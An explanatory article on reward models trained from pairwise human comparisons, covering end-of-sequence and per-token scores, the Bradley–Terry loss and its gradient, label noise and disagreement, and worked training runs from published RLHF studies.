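# Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons: how they score a response, and what their end-of-sequence and per-token outputs mean

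## What a reward model is for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Engineers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the response people prefer gets the higher number. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards answers that people like. During RLHF, the reward model scores the language model's responses in place of a human judge.

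Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and each trial needs a score. People can't score that many trials, so a reward model is trained on a smaller number of human judgments and scores all the trials. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million trials in each training run but collected only 5,000 human comparisons for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarization. That is one comparison for every 400 trials on the simplest tasks and one for every 33 on summarization.

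A hand-written formula would take less computation than a reward model, but for many qualities nobody has a good one. Summarization researchers long relied on ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that human judges preferred summaries optimized against a reward model to summaries optimized against ROUGE.

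### Tokens and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings from a fixed list that includes whole words, word fragments and punctuation marks. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler's team used had 50,257 tokens in its list. The *prompt* is the text a user supplies. The *response* is what the model generates after it, one token at a time, until it produces a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

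This example uses an invented prompt and responses. The prompt is "How do I hard-boil an egg?" Response A is "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Response B is "Boil it for a while, until it seems done." If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, A has thirteen tokens and B has eleven, not counting the end-of-sequence (EOS) token that ends each response.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers at every position. The last layer's list is the *hidden state* at that position, the network's internal summary of the text there. Layers combine information from different positions through attention. In a *causal* transformer, attention at each position can use only that token and earlier ones. A model that has to predict the next token needs this restriction, because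 otherwise it could copy the answer.

In the egg example, the hidden state at "for" in response A depends only on the prompt and "Boil it for". Response B opens with the same three words, so its first three hidden states are identical to A's. The responses first differ at the fourth token, which is "ten" in one and "a" in the other. The hidden state can reflect the whole response only at the EOS token.

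An ordinary language model has an output layer that turns each hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To build a reward model, engineers replace that layer with a much smaller one that turns a hidden state into a single number. They normally use the number at the last token as the response's score.

### Why people compare and do not grade

Most people can quickly say which of two responses is better, but their scores for a single response may be inconsistent. One person might give it nine out of ten and another six, and the same person's scores might drift over time. Ziegler and colleagues asked for absolute scores in their early experiments and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had reached the same view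 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where people judged simulated robots. Their main reason for using comparisons was that people answered them more consistently.

They also checked whether comparisons would do worse than grades if the grades were perfect. They replaced the human judge with a program that used the true reward of every clip of behaviour, then fitted one reward predictor to the true totals and another to comparisons between clips. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards there vary so widely in scale that the totals are hard to predict. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards, neither method was consistently better. So comparisons can have an advantage even without human inconsistency, though not on every kind of task.

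People sometimes disagree about which of two responses is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the contractors who labelled the data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A choice also doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. The label "A is better than B" is the same whether A is slightly clearer or B contains a serious error, so training has to infer the size of the gap from many choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and not as "an absolute measurement device".

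### The three stages

The standard recipe comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Lambert (2026) calls it canonical in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and later recipes mostly add stages to it.

A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. Given the egg question, it may well produce three more questions about eggs. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and engineers train the model to predict those answers token by token. The model then answers questions, but, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, this training doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice among synonyms. If the written answer is response A, replacing "ten minutes" with "two minutes" changes one token, as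 does replacing "cool it" with "chill it", and the method doesn't treat the first change as worse.

To train the reward model, engineers next sample several responses to each prompt, mostly from the fine-tuned model, and ask people which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues did this for 33,000 prompts and had each contractor rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields many pairs from one reading of the prompt. Each *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The reward model starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced, and training pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one. Suppose the trained model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of −0.3. The gap of 1.5 indicates how strongly the model predicts that people will prefer A. Each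 score means much less on its own, because training acts only on the differences between scores.

**Reinforcement learning against the reward model.** In reinforcement learning, whatever chooses the actions is called the *policy*. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are tokens. The policy receives a prompt and generates a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels. If the policy sometimes generates A and sometimes B, the updates move it towards A. The policy will also generate answers to the egg question that no person has compared, and the reward model scores those too.

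The policy is meant to find new answers, but the reward model has learned from a limited sample of text, and a policy that drifts far from that sample may produce responses that score well but read badly. The usual safeguard is to compare the policy with a third network, the *reference model*, which is a frozen copy of the language model, normally as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. If the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, the software subtracts an amount from the reward that grows with the ratio between the two probabilities. This is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength, and raising it keeps the policy closer to where it began but leaves it less free to increase the reward.

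According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler's experiments on writing style, the labelers judged only style, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues shows how much the last two stages add to the first more clearly than the work by Ouyang and colleagues on general requests. In the summarization work, people preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning. Some of this advantage comes from length, because the policies had learned to write longer summaries. For the larger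 policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, differences in length explain about a third of its lead over supervised learning. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But that result reflects the effect of all three stages together, and the original GPT-3 had never been trained to follow instructions.

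### From clips of behaviour to whole texts

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Their network assigned a reward to every time step, and they predicted a person's choice by adding up the rewards over each clip and comparing the two sums. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text without the sum. Their reward model returned one number for a prompt and its whole continuation, and labelers picked the best of four continuations. Stiennon and colleagues kept the single number, went back to pairs, and stated that the reward applies to entire summaries and not to intermediate steps. This kind of reward is simpler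 to collect than the original but coarser, because a score for a whole text isn't divided among its tokens, whereas the comparisons of clips trained the reward at every time step through the sum.

Developers now use both learned preference scores and automatic verifiers, which are programs that check whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or code passes its tests. When every task has such a check, developers may skip the reward model, as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. Preference scores are still used to improve open-ended quality. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put RLHF last in an eight-stage recipe for this purpose, and the stage raised their model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Some developers have also changed the type of reward model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a generative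 reward model, which generates written reasoning before it gives a score.

### One number for the response, one at every token

The small layer that turns a hidden state into a number can run at every position, not only at the end. A single pass over response A then gives fourteen numbers, one for each of the thirteen tokens and one for the EOS token. The last number is the *end score*, which serves as the score of the whole response. The others are *prefix scores*, which some software reports as per-token scores.

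The number at "ten" is the network's output for the prompt plus "Boil it for ten", not a score for the word "ten" alone, as the name might suggest. Responses A and B open with the same three words, so their first three prefix scores must be equal, however good or bad the rest of each response is.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a reproduction of the summarization work, gives a reward model's outputs for a summary that begins "Been with GF for 15" and ends "leave me alone?". The output is −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at "for", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. Reinforcement learning used only the 0.65. As Nikulkov (2026) notes in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, reward models are usually trained the same way, by fitting the final output to human comparisons and discarding the earlier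 outputs. The end score is therefore tied directly to what people preferred, while the meaning of a prefix score depends on whether the training loss included it.

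## The Bradley–Terry model and the pairwise loss

In the egg example, response A scored 1.5 higher than response B. From that gap, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time. Training works in the other direction, starting with the choices people made and fitting scores that make those choices probable.

### From strengths to scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 for experiments on qualities that no instrument measures, such as taste. In one of their examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on different diets. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who seems to have first proposed it for chess players in 1929.

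Each item has a *strength* p, which is a positive number. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Strengths of 6 and 2 give the same 75%, so Bradley and Terry removed the ambiguity by making all the strengths add up to 1.

Bradley fits the model to 372 taste-test comparisons among four variants of one product. The estimated strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. No taster compared the third variant with the fourth, but tasters compared each of them with the first and the second, so the model can still predict that the third would beat the fourth 62% of the time.

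A strength has to be positive, whereas a neural network's output can be any number. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), removes the restriction. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the *logistic function*, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 correspond to strengths of 7.39 and 2.72, so the probability that the first response is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. Applying σ to the difference between the scores gives the same result, σ(2 − 1) = 0.731.

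### The loss

For one preference pair, the probability of the choice that the person actually made is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). *Maximum likelihood* means setting the network's parameters so that the whole set of observed choices is as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximize into a quantity to minimize. The loss for one pair is

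loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, notes that maximizing the average probability would be a different objective. Suppose one set of scores gives two observed choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.5. The averages are equal, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so maximum likelihood favours the second set. A confident mistake costs more than a confident success earns.

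Some papers and software write the loss in another way. If Δ stands for the gap r_chosen − r_rejected, then

−log σ(Δ) = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))) = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

The function log(1 + exp(z)) is called *softplus*, so the loss is softplus applied to the difference between the scores, rejected minus chosen. This equals the negative log-sigmoid of the chosen score minus the rejected score. Some losses extend it by adding a margin or ranking several responses at once.

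### The gradient

Training changes the parameters according to the slope of the loss. Differentiating the softplus form with respect to the gap gives

d(loss)/dΔ = −exp(−Δ) / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = −(1 − σ(Δ))

The slope is negative, so widening the gap lowers the loss. Its size, 1 − σ(Δ), is the model's probability that the person would choose the rejected response. The gradient with respect to each score has this same size, and training raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one.

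| Chosen score | Rejected score | Probability of the choice | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the push is 0.269. If the scores are swapped, the push is 0.731, so the wrongly ordered pair counts almost three times as much. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a gap of 5 has almost no effect. The two scores don't necessarily move by equal amounts, because one network computes both and every change to its parameters affects both.

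The same weighting appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In its experiments, removing the weighting can cause the language model to degenerate. The experiments were on policies, though, so the weighting could matter less for a reward model.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability, loss or gradient in the table, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same values as 2 and 1. The constant can also differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on the egg prompt and subtracting 3 from every score on a prompt about tax would leave the probability of every observed choice unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on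 the prompt. It proves that equivalent functions give identical preference probabilities, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them.

A trained network still gives the answers to each prompt a definite overall level of score, which depends on the network's starting parameters and on how learning from one prompt shifts scores on others. Nobody judged whether an answer about eggs was better than an answer about tax, so a higher score for one doesn't reflect any such judgement. Some developers centre the scores after training, which sets the level by convention.

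The ambiguity does no harm when the task is to choose among responses to one prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy under a KL penalty, because adding a constant to the reward of every response changes the expected reward by the same amount under every policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) therefore requires only that unlimited preference data be enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, not that the data recover the exact rewards.

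### How disagreement sets the scale

The size of a reward gap has a basis in the data when people disagree about which response is better. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A. Each of those 73 choices contributes a gradient of size 1 − σ(Δ) that raises the gap Δ, and each of the other 27 contributes a gradient of size σ(Δ) that lowers it. The gradients balance when σ(Δ) = 0.73, so the gap is log(73/27), or about 1. If 90 people choose A, the gap is about 2.2.

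A score therefore depends on both how good a response is and how reliably people judge it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show this by adding random variation of scale b to each item's performance, which makes the probability that one item is preferred to another σ(difference in quality / b). If the difference in quality is 2, people prefer the better response 88% of the time when b is 1 and 73% when b is 2. Comparisons alone can't separate the difference in quality from b, so the fitted gap between the scores is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, even though the difference in quality is the same.

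If the comparisons were perfectly consistent, they would reveal only the order of the responses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this point about comparisons between sequences of behaviour. It finds that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones if the noise is logistic, because how often the lower-reward sequence is chosen reveals how far apart the two rewards are.

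If all 100 people choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. The same happens across a whole dataset whenever the network can order every training pair correctly. For example, two such pairs with gaps of 1 and 2 have an average loss of 0.220. Doubling every score makes the gaps 2 and 4 and cuts the average loss to 0.073, and doubling again cuts it further. In classical fitting, this problem produces an estimated strength of exactly zero. Bradley works through a variant of the taste test in which two products always beat the other two, and the losing products' strengths both go to zero.

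Contradictory labels stop the gap from growing. At a gap of 5, one choice that goes against the model's order pushes the gap down as hard as 148 choices that agree with it push it up. Limited training also stops the growth. Lambert reports that most developers go through the preference data only once, to avoid overfitting, so the final scale of the scores depends partly on how long training ran.

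### What the model assumes, and a test

Sun and colleagues describe one set of assumptions about labelers that leads to the formula. Each response has a fixed quality for a given prompt. Each labeler perceives that quality with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. Across labelers and responses, the difference between two biases follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution.

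Replacing the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve gives the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in applications. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a general framework of probabilistic rewards.

A much stronger assumption is that one score per response can account for all its comparisons. People can test this with three responses. If A beats B 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, and the gap between their scores is log(7/3), or 0.847. If B also beats C 70% of the time, that gap is 0.847 too. Gaps add up, so the gap between A and C must be 1.695, and A must beat C 84.5% of the time. Thurstone's model gives almost the same figure, 85.3%.

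People may not behave this way. For example, they might prefer A to B 70% of the time for its accuracy and B to C 70% of the time for its clarity, but prefer A to C only 60% of the time because C has some appeal next to A that it lacks next to B. No three scores can reproduce all three percentages. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the maximum likelihood fit gives 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C, so the fitted model predicts the largest margin for the pair that people found closest.

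The compromise also depends on which pairs people compared. In the same example, suppose the responses come from a policy that generates A and C ten times as often as B. Comparisons between A and C then dominate the data, and the fitted gap between them drops from 0.83 to 0.46, though nobody's preferences have changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that, in general, if no Bradley–Terry model matches the true preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution the responses came from.

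The model passes a check of this kind on the taste-test data. Bradley compared the fitted model with one that gives every pair its own free probability, and the difference was no larger than chance would explain (a chi-square statistic of 2.02 with 2 degrees of freedom). In his experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fits well, and when it doesn't, one of the products often has a characteristic the others lack.

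Responses from a language model can differ in many such characteristics at once, so the food results are weak support for using the Bradley–Terry model on text. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that human preferences break the assumptions behind a single utility score, because they shift over time, depend on context and can form cycles on complex questions. Bradley's test could measure how badly preferences break these assumptions, but it needs many comparisons of the same few items, which preference datasets usually lack.

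### Learning from responses that people compare once

This shortage of repeated comparisons also raises a theoretical question. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. The Arena data they cite covers 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. Classical fitting works well there. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so there are only N/2 comparisons for N responses.

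Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 80,000 responses that is roughly 900,000, but the dataset would have only 40,000. Classical fitting also needs a connected design, in which no group of items is cut off from the rest, and here every pair is cut off. If each response had its own free score, fitting would widen the gap between the two scores in each pair without limit, because the chosen response won its only comparison. Scores from different pairs would not be comparable. Even when labelers rank several responses per prompt, as in Ouyang et al., no comparison links one prompt to another.

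A reward model avoids this by computing every score from the text with one set of parameters, instead of storing a separate score for each response. A comparison on one prompt therefore changes scores on others. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes an earlier, small-scale use of the same idea. A. Springall made the logarithm of each item's strength a weighted sum of the item's measured features, so only the weights had to be estimated.

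Suppose a single feature records whether a response gives a definite quantity, such as "ten minutes" rather than "a while". People compare 100 pairs of responses, each for a different prompt, and only one response in each pair gives a quantity. If they choose that response 73 times, the best weight for the feature is log(73/27), or about 1, because the score gap in every pair equals the weight. Each response appears in only one comparison, but all 100 comparisons help estimate the weight. The weight also applies to new responses, which a table with a separate score for each response wouldn't cover.

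In a reward model, the hidden state at the last token provides the features, and the small output layer holds the weights. If engineers freeze the rest of the network, the model is exactly Springall's, with thousands of features that nobody chose by hand. Usually they train the rest of the network too, so the features adapt to the comparisons. Any feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses and cancels out, so its contribution to the score is part of the undetermined constant. If there are fewer pairs than features, some set of weights can usually match every training label, including the wrong ones, and the scores can again grow without limit.

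Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of learning can work in principle. They use the Bradley–Terry loss to train a small neural network that scores a fixed *embedding*, a list of numbers representing a prompt and response. They assume that the true reward changes smoothly with the embedding, that people seldom compare responses of very different quality, that the network has a suitable size and sparsity, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, as comparisons accumulate, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, and the differences between scores approach the true differences over most of the embedding space.

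The theorem doesn't predict how accurate a real reward model will be. One factor in its error bound shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows, but the rate depends on the length of the embedding. For an embedding of 2,000 numbers and a moderately smooth reward, this factor is roughly n^−0.002, so doubling the data reduces it by about 0.14%, while another factor in the bound grows faster than that. The proof also treats the embedding as fixed. The theorem covers only pairs like those in the training data, so if each training pair compares two responses to the same prompt, it guarantees nothing about reward differences between responses to different prompts.

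The proof implies that recovering scores from probabilities is much less reliable when one response nearly always wins. Mistaking a 50% probability for 49.5% shifts the estimated score gap by 0.02, but mistaking 99% for 98.5% shifts it by 0.41. Comparisons between responses of similar quality therefore give the most precise estimates of the gap.

### Getting only the order right

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs accurate probabilities. If an engineer generates many responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores that rank the responses correctly lead to the same choice. Their weaker requirement, *order consistency*, is that a better response always gets a higher score, however the learned score stretches or compresses the true reward.

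The order of the scores is enough to pick the best response, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the formula for the best policy in that setting. For a given prompt, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and β is 1. If the better response scores 1 point higher, the best policy gives it 73% of the time. If it scores 2 points higher, that rises to 88%.

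Sun and colleagues also prove that a model whose predictions match nearly all human labels will mostly match the true order. This condition is hard to meet, because even the theorem's loosest case requires the model to match more than 85% of the labels. The labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each pair had a right answer and labelers made independent mistakes at the same rate, each labeler would be right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of their labels.

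An alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss splits up the pairs. Every chosen response gets the label 1, every rejected response gets the label 0, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single prompt and response. The score is the classifier's *logit*, the logarithm of the predicted odds of being chosen. Bradley–Terry estimates the probability that one response beats another particular one, whereas the classifier estimates the probability that a response wins, averaged over the responses it could be paired with. Engineers can use any standard classification software, including decision-tree software, because the classifier processes one response at a time.

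To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues generated responses with six language models on two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Instead of human labelers, they used existing reward models, whose scores they treated as the true rewards. They added random errors to the labels, more often when two responses had similar scores. They then trained small networks on fixed embeddings, used each network to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and measured the true reward of the pick. They did more than 12,000 runs across all variations.

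With 40,000 labels, Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased, and they generally did better at error rates of around 30% or more. They also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels, but that comparison used an error rate of nearly 30%, which favours classifiers. By the calculation above, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers had an error rate of about 16%, between the ranges where each method had a clear lead.

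The Bradley–Terry assumptions held exactly in these experiments, because the simulated labelers made errors according to the logistic formula, so a violation of those assumptions can't explain the classifiers' success. Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier has an easier quantity to learn. A response's average chance of winning varies less than its chance against each particular opponent, so noisy labels obscure it less. Their networks were small, shared one untuned configuration and didn't adapt the embedding, so the result may not carry over to reward models in which the whole transformer is trained.

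Sun and colleagues also question the practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Two responses to one prompt are often about equally good, and labelers make more mistakes on close pairs. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, pairing responses from different prompts increases both the average difference in quality and the share of correct labels. In their experiments, such pairs produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were close in quality. The advantage nearly disappeared when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses.

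Human labelers might not reproduce that gain. The simulated labeler could compare an answer about eggs with an answer about tax because it had a score for each, but a person would have to decide what "better" means across two unrelated requests. And if the reward models used as ground truth were trained only on pairs that share a prompt, their training data never determined how scores on different prompts should compare.

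## Preference data and the training run

A training run starts with prompts, two or more responses to each, and people to compare the responses. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose the better one. To make the pairs more diverse, Meta sampled the two responses from different versions of its chat model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

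Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way, in weekly batches. Before each further round of training, it gathered new comparisons of responses from the latest version of the chat model, because a reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training data.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason annotators disagree. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to pick labelers, who agreed with each other 73% of the time, but a second group, hired without the test, agreed 77% of the time. In the earlier summarization project, even the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of pairs.

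Collecting several judgments of each pair makes it possible to find doubtful pairs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to rate each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. They then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three judgments were more than two steps apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though much of the rise followed automatically from removing the judgments that disagreed.

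### One run, step by step

The reward models in Huang and colleagues' 2024 study make a good worked example because the team published its code and settings. The study reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries of Reddit posts. Current projects use far more data.

They began with open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 116,722 human-written summaries and, as usual, started the reward model from a copy of that fine-tuned model. *Llama 2* starts its reward models from the chat model itself because a reward model that knows less than the policy could favour facts that the policy has invented.

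The new output layer is a linear head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state. The training code in Ai2's *Reward Modeling (RM)* uses the same rule. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the standard deviation is about 0.022. If the numbers in the hidden state are around 1 in size, the first scores have a spread of about 1, whatever the size of the model. These scores don't yet reflect which summary people prefer, because the weights are random.

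The training data contained 92,858 preference pairs. For each pair, the software joined the post to the chosen summary and, separately, to the rejected one. It added an EOS token to each sequence and padded the shorter ones. The network scored both sequences, and the pairwise loss compared the two end scores. Each update used 64 pairs, so one pass through the data took 1,451 updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, started at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and decreased over the run.

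Training stopped after one pass through the data, or *epoch*, as is usual. Meta did the same for *Llama 2*, after longer training had led to overfitting in early experiments. On a second pass, the network can lower the loss by memorizing the labels it saw on the first, including the wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues then measured accuracy on new pairs, meaning how often the response that the labeler chose got the higher end score. These are averages over four runs:

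| Validation pairs | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Reddit pairs | 0.628 | 0.669 | 0.689 |
| Labelling batch 11 | 0.508 | 0.603 | 0.653 |
| Labelling batch 13 | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.745 |
| Confidence 1 | 0.693 | 0.758 | 0.795 |
| Confidence 4 | 0.580 | 0.562 | 0.589 |
| Confidence 6 | 0.563 | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Confidence 9 | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.765 |
| News articles | 0.627 | 0.665 | 0.686 |

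The accuracy of 0.689 is only about four points below the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other. The validation pairs were also harder in one respect, because they matched up 241 different combinations of summary writers, compared with 47 in training. Accuracy on news articles was almost the same as on Reddit posts, although the reward models had never trained on news.

The labelling batch mattered more than model size. On batch 11 the smallest model did no better than chance, while on batch 13 it beat both larger ones. Little documentation of the batches survives, so the cause is unclear.

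Huang and colleagues expected high accuracy at confidence 9 but were puzzled to find it at confidence 1 too. The scale probably runs from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other, with doubt in the middle, which would explain the low accuracy at 4 and 6 and the absence of results at 5. If so, accuracy rises with annotators' certainty, as it does in *Llama 2*, whose helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of the pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better" and on 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure".

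### Several responses to one prompt

Ranking K responses to a prompt gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within one epoch. Each response appeared in K − 1 pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times.

Their solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and average the losses:

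loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Training groups all the pairs from one prompt into a single update and divides their summed loss by the number of pairs. With each response contributing to only one update, overfitting disappeared. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as a prompt with four (six pairs). Grouping also saves computation, because the network scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores, while processing the 36 pairs separately would take 72 scorings.

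The *Plackett–Luce* model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats the whole ranking as one observation. It assumes that a person picks the best of the K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. If r_1 is the score of the top-ranked response and r_K the score of the last, then

P(ranking) = ∏ exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + exp(r_(k+1)) + … + exp(r_K)), for k = 1 to K

and the loss is −log P(ranking). With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

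Suppose three responses to the egg question score 2, 1 and 0, and a labeler ranks them in that order. The probability of picking the first from all three is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.665. The probability of then picking the second over the third is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.731. The ranking's probability is the product, 0.486. Treating the ranking as three independent pairwise choices would give 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. The two figures differ partly because independent choices can form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain. Cycles take up 13% of the probability here.

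*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses learning from both kinds of comparison. According to Lambert, the Starling chat models used the K-wise loss, but none of the popular changes to the basic loss has become standard.

Annotators can also edit the response they chose to improve it, which gives three responses in a known order: edited, chosen, rejected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators sometimes did this. Meta put each prompt and all its responses into one sequence, with the responses in random order. This made training more efficient without reducing accuracy in Meta's tests.

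### Strong preferences and ties

The basic loss treats "slightly better" and "significantly better" as the same label. To use the difference, *Llama 2* subtracts a *margin* m from the score gap, with a larger margin for a stronger preference:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

If the gap is 1 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.693, the same as for two equal scores without a margin. The gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.5, compared with 0.269 under the basic loss. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed.

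With a margin, however, the score gap no longer corresponds to the share of people who prefer a response. Suppose 73 of 100 people choose response A, and every label has a margin of 1. The gap settles at 1.64, compared with about 1 without the margin, so the usual formula would give 84% as the share of people who choose A.

*UltraFeedback* (2023) combines data from several sources and bases the margin on the difference between the two responses' ratings. Because rating scales differ between datasets, it rescales the margins to between 0 and 1 to keep training stable. It uses no margin for datasets that have only rankings.

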